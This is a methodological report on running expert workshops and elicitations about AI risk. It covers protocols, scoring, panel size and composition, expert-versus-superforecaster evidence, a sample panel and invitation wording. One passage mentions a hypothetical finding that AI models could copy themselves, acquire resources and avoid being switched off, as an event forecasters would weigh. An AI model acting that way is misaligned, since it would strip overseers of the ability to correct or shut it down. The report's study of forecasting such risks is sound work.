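# Expert workshops on the future of AI: how invitations, panel choice and preparation affect group judgements

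## What an expert workshop produces and how its quality is measured

In an expert workshop on the future of AI, people who know the subject judge questions that nobody can yet settle by measurement, such as how soon AI systems will reach some level of ability or how likely they are to cause a given kind of harm. Some workshops produce written or acted-out scenarios, while others produce numbers. The procedure for producing the numbers is usually called expert elicitation, a planned way of collecting experts' judgements, usually as numbers with uncertainty. The experts who take part in an elicitation are its panel. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for health economists, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call an elicitation "structured" only if it follows a protocol prepared in advance. They also distinguish it from ordinary consultation,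 in which experts discuss a problem or check someone else's work without quantifying their own uncertainty.

Regulators use expert elicitation when data are scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, but the risks of advanced AI are harder to estimate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that some of the harms people fear most, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no precedent. Other harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, differ from past cases in ways that make historical figures a weak guide. Even for harms that have already happened, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found little data directly linking the damage to the use of AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

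Expert panels can produce probability estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if things carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Critics doubt that such percentages mean much. One reason, given in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that forecasters rely on intuition to choose which past events to use for comparison.

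### From the invitation to the final number

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a good one to follow from start to finish, because Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe every step, including the emails, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The guide is for conservation scientists, but in their AI pilot Murray and colleagues fitted a shortened version of the protocol into a two-hour online session.

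Preparation takes two weeks to four months. The organisers write the questions, ask at least two specialists to check them for ambiguities, and list people to approach. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 participants. At least three weeks before the first meeting, the organisers send each candidate a short email with a project statement, a consent form and a timetable. At that meeting, usually a teleconference, they explain the procedure and the reasons for it. From then until the discussion, participants may consult any source and any person except one another.

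Participants have about two weeks to investigate the questions and answer in private. For a quantity, each participant gives four figures in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. For the probability of a single event, participants give only the two bounds and a best guess.

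One person may have given a 60% range and another a 90% range, so an analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level, often 80%. If a participant's best guess is 30, with bounds of 20 and 60 and a confidence of 50%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/50, which gives new bounds of 14 and 78. Participants who think the new range misstates their view can change it in the next round.

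Everyone then sees a graph of all the answers under codenames, and the panel discusses it. A facilitator asks what could make the true value very high or very low. People compare evidence and often discover that they have read the question differently, but they do not try to agree. Each person then makes a second estimate in private, and the analyst takes separate arithmetic means of the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds.

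An example in the guide shows how much discussion can change a group's estimate. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. In the first round, all but one of the participants answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so large that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people, including the outlier, revised their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the outlier's correction, and the median would have been 0.5 or less even before the discussion. The example therefore shows the weakness of the arithmetic mean as much as the value of discussion.

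IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers and reasons between rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. In classic Delphi, the experts have no other contact, and the rounds continue in the expectation that answers will converge. Researchers have never settled on how much agreement counts as consensus, and Soares and colleagues report thresholds from 51% to 80%. IDEA replaces the search for consensus with one open discussion and a fixed stopping point.

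The nominal group technique brings small groups together face to face, and one common recommendation is a maximum of seven people. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* describes four stages, in which participants write down ideas in silence, take turns reading them out one at a time, clarify them, and then vote on or rank them. The technique suits a workshop whose product is a list of priorities. It can also produce forecasts, but *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites several studies suggesting that it is less accurate and reliable than Delphi.

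### Scoring answers when the truth arrives

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which scored forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, separates three qualities of a good estimate. Accuracy is how close a best estimate comes to the true value. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches how often the expert is right, so that 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Informativeness is how narrow the intervals are.

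Suppose three experts forecast what percentage of the tasks in some test an AI system will complete next year, and the result is 60.

| Expert | Best estimate | 80% interval | Distance from 60 | Width of interval | Contains 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 to 70 | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| B | 61 | 20 to 95 | 1 | 75 | Yes |
| C | 57 | 54 to 59 | 3 | 5 | No |

Expert B is the most accurate but the least informative, because an interval of 20 to 95 is little help for planning. Expert C's interval is the most informative, but it missed the true value. Expert A gave perhaps the most useful answer, despite having the least accurate best estimate. These answers don't show who is well calibrated, because calibration can only be judged over many questions. If C's 80% intervals contained the true value on only four questions out of ten, C would be overconfident. The width of the intervals also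 has to count, because an expert who always answered "0 to 100" would include the true value every time without giving any useful information.

The common measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

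The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 100% to sound decisive, they can expect a worse score of 0.30. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### The error of a panel's average

Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel, and it works less well the more alike the mistakes are. If n experts estimate the same quantity and the organiser reports the plain average, its expected squared error is

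**b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]**

Here b is the panel's bias, or how far its members lean too high or too low on average, and σ is the standard deviation of one expert's error around that lean. The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) gives the part in σ and ρ and notes that a common bias adds its own square. The variance of an average of n errors is the sum of n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², divided by n², which simplifies to the part in σ and ρ above. This assumes that all experts have the same σ and all pairs the same ρ, which no real panel satisfies exactly.

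With b = 5 and σ = 10, say in percentage points, the expected squared error comes out as follows.

| Correlation ρ | 1 expert | 10 experts | 40 experts | Limit for a huge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 35 | 27.5 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 62 | 56.75 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 89 | 86 | 85 |

The bottom row matters most to organisers. When ρ is 0.6, expanding the panel from 10 experts to 40 means recruiting and scheduling thirty more people, and it reduces the error by 3 points. Keeping the panel at 10 and halving its bias would reduce the error from 89 to about 70. Lowering ρ to 0.3 would reduce it to 62.

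Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the same point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* by equating a set of dependent sources to a smaller number of independent ones. Leaving bias aside, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.6, it is about 1.6 for a panel of 10 or a panel of 40.

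*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels, with 698 experts in total, on questions whose answers later became known. It recorded where the true answer fell in each expert's stated distribution, and these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. A correlation of positions is not quite a correlation of raw errors, so 0.39 should not go straight into the formula, but it makes a ρ near zero hard to believe. Panels of language models do worse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models on estimation puzzles and found a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different models. At that correlation, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Human experts have more varied histories than language models, so this result illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the correlation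 in a human panel.

Cooke's data also show a limit of the formula, which assumes that σ settles to a stable value. The experts' errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses kept occurring, and larger panels did not have smaller errors when Cooke averaged their best estimates. The method of combining answers mattered far more than panel size. In a related set of 49 panels, averages of the experts' medians missed by a mean of 1,472 times the true value. When the analysts instead pooled the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result, the mean miss was 3.8 times the true value. A plain average of best guesses is therefore a poor choice for quantities that may range over several orders of magnitude. Fortuna and Bertalanič, for instance, work with logarithms.

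An organiser's early decisions affect the formula in two ways. The first is through who comes, which mainly changes b. Honest people can judge the same evidence differently. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) gives the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who share the same information about a development but disagree about how much it will harm a habitat. Suppose half of a field rates some AI risk 8 points too high and the other half rates it 8 points too low. A balanced panel has a bias of zero. If only one half accepts the invitation, b is 8 and the error cannot fall below 64, however many more people from that half accept. Selection bias is the gap between the views of those who take part and the views of everyone the organiser meant to represent.

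The other route is through what all the participants have read or heard, which affects both b and ρ. Imagine ten unbiased experts with independent errors and a σ of 10, so that their average has an expected squared error of 10. The organiser sends them background reading, the evidence that participants receive before their first estimate, and it contains a figure that is 12 points too high. Each expert moves halfway towards that figure, which halves their independent error but adds the same 6-point error to every estimate. An individual's expected squared error falls from 100 to 61, but that of the panel's average rises from 10 to 38.5. If the figure had been off by only 4 points, the panel's average would have improved too, with its expected squared error falling to 6.5. Over a whole set of questions, background reading adds to b if it always errs in one direction, and to ρ if it errs high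 on some questions and low on others.

### When the truth will not arrive in time

All these measures need a known answer. Most questions about AI catastrophe will not have one for years or decades, and a score will be of little use if the catastrophe happens. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and few good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome. So organisers have to judge quality partly by proxies.

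Agreement among participants is a poor proxy for quality. In Cooke's panels, it did not predict performance. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of language models debate for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the answers shared was essentially unchanged.

Coherence is easier to defend as a measure of quality. A participant who gives a 40% chance that some dangerous capability appears by 2035, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, has committed to at least a 4% chance of disaster. If the same person elsewhere puts the total at 1%, at least one of the three answers is wrong, and the facilitator can ask which. Coherent answers can still all be wrong, so this check detects inconsistency but not bias.

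Test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, come closer to measuring skill. Hemming and colleagues consider them the best available check where nobody can verify the real estimates. In Cooke's method, panels answer 14 of them on average, and experts who do well can receive more weight in the final figure. Soares and colleagues describe a panel on antibiotic resistance whose ten test questions covered the same resistance rates in earlier periods. An AI workshop can seldom find test questions so close to its real ones. It might ask experts to predict benchmark results due in three months, but skill at that may not carry over to a question about the next thirty years.

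Karger and colleagues propose measures that rely on other people's judgements, including how well a forecaster predicts what other forecasters will say. One version, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for coming close to the estimate of another group working on the same question. In an experiment that *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews, people under this rule were slightly but not significantly less accurate than people scored against the truth, and clearly more accurate than people with no such incentive. The method is weak against correlated errors, the mistakes that panel members share, because two groups that have read the same misleading briefing will predict each other very well and so score well.

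Organisers can also assess the reasons participants write down beside their numbers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes a way to grade them, in which a language model reads each forecaster's explanation and scores it 0, 1 or 2 on each of 60 patterns, such as the use of past occurrences and data. An organiser without such a system can still read the explanations for the same patterns, and can also check whether participants who gave the same number reached it by different reasoning or by the same reasoning, which grading each explanation separately would miss.

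## Choosing the panel

An organiser choosing a panel cannot know how large its members' errors will be or which way they will lean. The organiser can only look up information such as job titles, publications, reputations and public statements. Researchers have compared several of these with people's later accuracy, and most predict it poorly.

### Who counts as an expert

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation is a good way to pick experts. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, animal and plant health, and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. Afterwards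 they answered five to ten of these questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

Participants' ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 overall with the average ratings their peers gave them, and the agreement was strong even where most participants had never met. In every workshop, peer ratings rose with years of experience. But peer ratings were a poor guide to who would be right. The table gives the correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors, so a negative figure means that highly rated people came closer to the truth.

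| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2. Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3. Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4. Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5. Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these figures is statistically significant, but that is fairly weak evidence against reputation, because in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to pass the usual test. Workshop 5 only just missed it. Nine of the twelve figures are negative, and pooling the workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, gives a correlation of about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it. So reputation probably carries some information, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. An organiser who fills a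 panel from the top of the reputation list gains little, and takes on any lean that the most respected people share.

The group's average also did about as well as its most highly rated member, or better, in all but one workshop. This comparison favours the group a little, because it uses the group's average after discussion but that member's answers from before the discussion.

Hemming and colleagues tried a longer list of predictors in a study of the Great Barrier Reef. They emailed 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round. Thirty came from the researchers' own professional networks, 18 from peer recommendations, 16 from a marine science conference, and the rest by word of mouth or through help with the questions. The researchers asked 14 questions about conditions on the reef in the coming months but could score only 13, because the method of recording turtle strandings changed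 midway.

Recruitment source made no clear difference to accuracy, calibration or the width of people's intervals. Neither did academic title, type of employer, age, nationality or experience of giving expert advice on the reef. Self-rated knowledge of a topic barely predicted accuracy on that topic, with correlations between −0.01 and −0.17. People who had published at least one paper or report were better calibrated than those who had published none, but calibration did not keep rising with the number of publications.

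The clearest difference, which Hemming and colleagues had not expected, was between men and women. Men's 80% intervals contained the truth 61% of the time and women's 81% of the time, though women's intervals were somewhat wider. One study of reef forecasts doesn't justify selecting panellists by gender, but it is a reason to be careful with nominations. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as people they considered experts. This may not be favouritism, since the balance of men and women in the field is unknown, but a panel built from those nominations would have drawn mostly on the more overconfident group. An organiser who relied on peer recommendations alone would also have missed the most accurate participants, which is unsurprising because three quarters of the panel had arrived by other routes.

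Both studies compared people who already knew something about the subject, so they do not show that knowledge is useless. Hemming and colleagues count anyone who knows enough to understand the questions as an expert. They also distinguish knowledge of a field from the ability to apply it to new circumstances and the ability to express it in numbers. A CV is mainly evidence of knowledge. Questions about AI catastrophe depend heavily on the other two abilities, because no such catastrophe has happened and the answer has to be a probability. It is therefore sensible to treat credentials as a minimum requirement. Among people who meet it, the organiser does better to choose those who differ from one another, and to use test questions to find out who is good with numbers.

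### How many people to seat

Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which dropouts left with between five and nine people each. Their error score runs from 0 (perfect) to 0.31 (worst possible). After discussion, the median score fell from 0.042 to 0.035 for individuals and from 0.032 to 0.027 for groups, and six of the eight groups beat three quarters of the individuals. Pooling the answers of all 58 people who finished gave a score of 0.029, no better than a typical small group.

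This is because experts' errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.4, a panel of eight would be equivalent to 2.1 independent experts and a panel of 58 to 2.4. The eight groups were also drawn at random from one pool, so combining them could not remove any bias the pool had, and extra people help more if they come from a different pool.

Research on medical guideline groups gives similar numbers. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, cite a review, based mainly on social and organisational psychology, which concluded that reliability probably falls quickly below about six members and improves little above about twelve. Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, put the best size for a small group at eight to ten, although larger groups have worked. A panel of hundreds makes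 sense for describing a whole field or comparing parts of it, but it is an inefficient way to improve accuracy.

The organiser also has to allow for dropouts. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they had taken on too much. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group. Only 19% of the people they emailed finished both rounds. At that rate, an organiser who wants 16 people at the end needs to send about 85 invitations, although one who knows the candidates personally should manage with fewer.

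### Fields, employers and interests

The best evidence that the mix of a panel changes its answers comes from medicine, where panels often rate how appropriate a treatment is for a type of patient. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, gathered 22 studies that compared members within a panel and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to consider it more appropriate than those who do not. People whose work has to meet a set of performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than other people are. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about which characteristics matter apart from specialty, and no clear pattern between countries.

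In one experiment, 346 participants in 20 groups rated four mental health treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Some groups mixed general practitioners with mental health professionals, and others contained only general practitioners. The largest differences were between the two professions, and differences by age or sex were much smaller. The professions differed in both their first ratings and how much they changed them between rounds.

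That second difference matters for any panel that estimates twice. Suppose half of a panel puts a risk at 20% and the other half puts it at 4%, for an average of 12%. If the first half moves halfway towards the second after discussion and the second half stays put, the average falls to 8%, even without new evidence. The average of a panel with equal numbers from two fields can therefore end up closer to the view of the field whose members are more stubborn.

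In an AI workshop, an engineer at an AI company is like the surgeon who performs the operation and, if the workshop's results may lead to regulation, also like the clinician who has to meet the criteria. A researcher whose grants depend on AI being dangerous also has an interest in the results, though all of these people may be honest.

They may also be right, since a surgeon who favours an operation may have seen it work more often than anyone else in the room. Eccles and colleagues report that in all five studies comparing single-discipline groups with mixed ones, the mixed groups made more conservative recommendations, but there was no gold standard to show which recommendations were better. The medical evidence is therefore strong that a panel's composition affects its recommendations, but much weaker on which composition is accurate. The review that Fretheim and colleagues cite concluded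 that varied groups can perform better than uniform ones, with some risk of conflict between members. Another study they describe gives a further reason not to rely on specialists alone. Among people who wrote medical reviews, those with more expertise had stronger opinions beforehand, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) let specialists join fully in a guideline group's discussion but gave them no vote. An AI workshop could similarly ask a company engineer what unreleased systems can do, but leave the engineer's estimate of catastrophic risk out of the average. This works best when someone has information the others lack and a large stake in the answer. It won't stop the other participants from deferring to the engineer.

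### The gap between AI experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much the choice of panel can affect forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters (generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2%. Four months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates together. The groups were much closer on nuclear war.

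With a gap that wide, the mix of panelists can determine the result. Suppose that each member of a 16-person panel gives their own group's median, 3% for AI experts and roughly 0.4% for superforecasters. With twelve AI experts and four superforecasters, the panel's mean is 2.35% and its median is 3%. With four experts and twelve superforecasters, the mean is 1.05% and the median is 0.4%.

The groups differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement as well as in expertise. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them treat AI catastrophe as a priority. One recruitment call,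 *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the movement's forum and asked applicants for their views on existential risk. Attending a meetup does not make someone wrong, but the difference in attendance means that comparing specialists with generalists partly meant comparing people from different social circles.

Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. An organiser who adds a biologist and a nuclear analyst from the same circle may therefore broaden the panel's expertise without adding a new outlook.

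Selection may also have worked in the other direction. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about who had stayed away. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have declined because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters had told him that they didn't believe in the risks and wouldn't enjoy forecasting them. Karger was less concerned about selection among the experts, because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. This is only partly reassuring, since people who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer surveys about it.

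The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters, at about 51% compared with 19%. An organiser who sees a difference like that should compare the first estimates of those who left and those who stayed.

### How their forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

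| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four outcomes. For each outcome, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' measures how strongly the result favours the experts' view of AI progress. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of that view. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve. Counting them as a single piece of evidence gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, and the right figure is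 probably closer to that.

Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may reflect superior knowledge of AI, or a specialist's habit of expecting a lot from their own subject, which happened to make them more accurate in this case.

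Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, so a minimum level of knowledge or skill is worth requiring. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. An organiser can compute both rules' forecasts in advance and ask anyone who departs from them to explain why.

More recent AI forecasts show the same pattern. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts on the same panel. AI systems reached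 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

AI researchers made such errors too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

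Todd chose which forecasts to revisit and had made some of them, and many of the examples measure the same burst of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend on Cybench, and others had expected companies to be more reluctant to report their results. People can therefore forecast AI progress, at least a year ahead, and those who follow the field closely seem to do it better than generalists.

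### Whether this makes the experts right about catastrophe

The experts did better on benchmarks, but that makes them more likely to be right about extinction only if the beliefs that helped them there are also the ones that make them worried.

The tournament provides little evidence of this. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This is a crude test, because many of the resolved questions were unrelated to AI. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made much the same short-run forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.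 If worried and unworried people predict the same benchmark scores, the scores cannot show which group is right.

The institute's other proxy for quality was how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. But this proxy is poor at detecting mistakes that the whole group shares.

In a follow-up project with 22 people, the worried members put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups expected very powerful AI by then, with probabilities of 88% and 90% respectively. If the sceptics became certain that such AI would arrive and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. Almost the whole gap comes from what the two groups expect to happen after the technology exists, and benchmarks do not test those expectations.

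A better argument for giving the experts' record some weight comes from the project's question about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so much of their dispute is about timing. A sceptic who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected therefore has a reason to move some of that 30% into this century.

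The participants themselves expected a small effect. They estimated how they would change their minds if various events happened by 2030, and they expected even the most informative question to narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about one point. One possible event was a finding by independent evaluators that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below 25%.

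Todd's tally gives another reason to avoid the shortcut. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, even though they badly underestimated what the models would be able to do. Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires knowing both how quickly AI improves and how quickly it changes the world, and someone can be right about one and wrong about the other.

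An organiser can split the question by expertise. People with a good record of forecasting AI progress should have the most influence on the estimate of when a capability will arrive. Estimating the chance that someone uses it to do great harm, and that defences fail, requires people who know about attacks, epidemics, wars and institutions.

### A seating plan for sixteen people

Suppose a workshop has to estimate the chance that AI contributes to an event that kills more than a million people within ten years. The participants first consider when the necessary capabilities will arrive, then how likely someone is to misuse them or lose control of them, and then how well defences will work. The "Earlier view" column shows how each candidate's estimate of the danger compares with the other candidates' estimates. The organiser can find these estimates in published statements or ask a short screening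 question.

| Seat | Person | Earlier view | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer who trains models at a leading AI company | Middle | Has worked with systems that outsiders have not seen |
| 2 | Engineer at a rival company | Low | Keeps one employer's outlook from standing for the whole industry |
| 3 | Government tester of dangerous capabilities | High | Measures what models can do and has no product to sell |
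| 4 | University AI researcher without company funding | Low | Has the technical knowledge without the commercial stake |
| 5 | AI safety researcher who expects serious trouble | High | Can explain in detail how people might lose control of a system |
| 6 | AI safety researcher who doubts it | Low | Knows the same arguments and rejects them |
| 7 | Biosecurity specialist | High | Knows which steps between a design and an outbreak AI could shorten |
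| 8 | Head of network security at a hospital or power company | Middle | Knows how slowly real organisations fix known weaknesses |
| 9 | Scholar of war and deterrence | Middle | A million deaths might require a conflict between states, which few engineers have studied |
| 10 | Public health emergency planner | Middle | Knows what limits deaths once a disaster has begun |
| 11 | Economist who studies how technologies spread | Low | Can judge the delay between what AI can do and what people use it for |
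| 12 | Safety regulator from nuclear power or aviation | Middle | Has seen safeguards fail and has no career in AI to protect |
| 13 | AI specialist from China | Middle | Knows developers and rules that the others know only at second hand |
| 14 | Superforecaster with good scores on recent AI questions | High | Combines skill with numbers and a record on the part that moves fastest |
| 15 | Superforecaster without a special interest in AI | Low | Will begin with how often comparable disasters have happened |
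| 16 | Insurance analyst who prices rare disasters | High | Is used to telling a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 |

Five panellists start with a high estimate, five with a low one and six in between. The high and low groups each include AI specialists and people from other fields, so if the specialists' final estimates differ from the others', the organiser will know that starting opinions don't fully explain the difference.

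For the discussion, the panel can split into two groups of eight, with seats 1, 4, 5, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 14 in one and the rest in the other. Each group then has one of the two company engineers, one of the two safety researchers, one of the two superforecasters, and people from both ends of the range. If the groups start with similar judgements and finish with very different ones, something in the discussion changed at least one group's judgements, and the organiser can look for it in the notes. If a quarter of the panel drops out, as in the Great Barrier Reef study, each group will still have about six people.

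A balanced panel guards against one-sided recruitment, but its average estimate can still be wrong. Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates, because both could be too high or too low. The organiser should therefore publish the estimates by field and by earlier view beside the overall figure, and recalculate that figure with each set of seats left out. Readers could then see whether, for example, removing the three forecasting and insurance seats doubles it.

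No AI model gets a seat on the panel, although a model's forecast may be worth having. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the difference in accuracy between several models and superforecasters is already not statistically significant. The organiser can print a model's forecast beside the panel's result after the final round, so that it does not anchor the panellists' judgements. Giving seats to several models would add little, because their errors are so similar.

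When a candidate declines, the replacement should have the same background and earlier view. The organiser should also count acceptances by earlier view. If eight of the first ten worried candidates accept and only two of the first ten doubtful ones do, those who accept may also be unusual for their category. Filling the remaining seats with whoever is keenest will then make the problem worse.

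## Writing the invitation

The wording of an invitation can change a workshop's result in two ways. First, it affects who accepts. A researcher who has worried about AI for years may welcome an email headed "Preventing AI catastrophe", while a colleague who finds the subject overblown may delete it. Second, those who accept get an impression of what the organiser expects before they have seen any evidence. This can push all their estimates in the same direction, as a misleading figure in the background reading would.

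### Why people accept

Most research on invitations comes from surveys, where leverage-salience theory is a common explanation of why people accept or decline. Groves, Singer and Corning set it out in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000). The leverage of a feature of the request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment, is how much that feature matters to a particular person, and it can count for or against accepting. The feature's salience is how prominent it is in the request. *‘You’re Not My Friend’* (Woronkowicz, Hale and colleagues, 2020) explains that the theory pictures the decision as a scale, with each feature as a weight. Leverage is the weight's distance from the pivot, and making a feature more salient makes the weight heavier.

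The same sentence can therefore attract one person and put off another. The words "catastrophic risk" have a lot of leverage, in opposite directions, for someone who has built a career on the subject and someone who considers it a distraction. If the email opens with those words, they dominate both decisions. If it opens with the date, the fee and the kind of work involved, the topic counts for less, although neither person's opinions have changed. An organiser has a good deal of control over salience but little over leverage.

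People often cite the topic when they explain why they would take part in a survey. Singer's *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* reports that willing participants mentioned interest in the topic, along with a wish to be heard or to help the research. Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a German survey in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for taking part. It also cites an earlier finding that interest in the topic named in a subject line strongly affects whether someone opens the email, so selection can begin before anyone reads the invitation itself.

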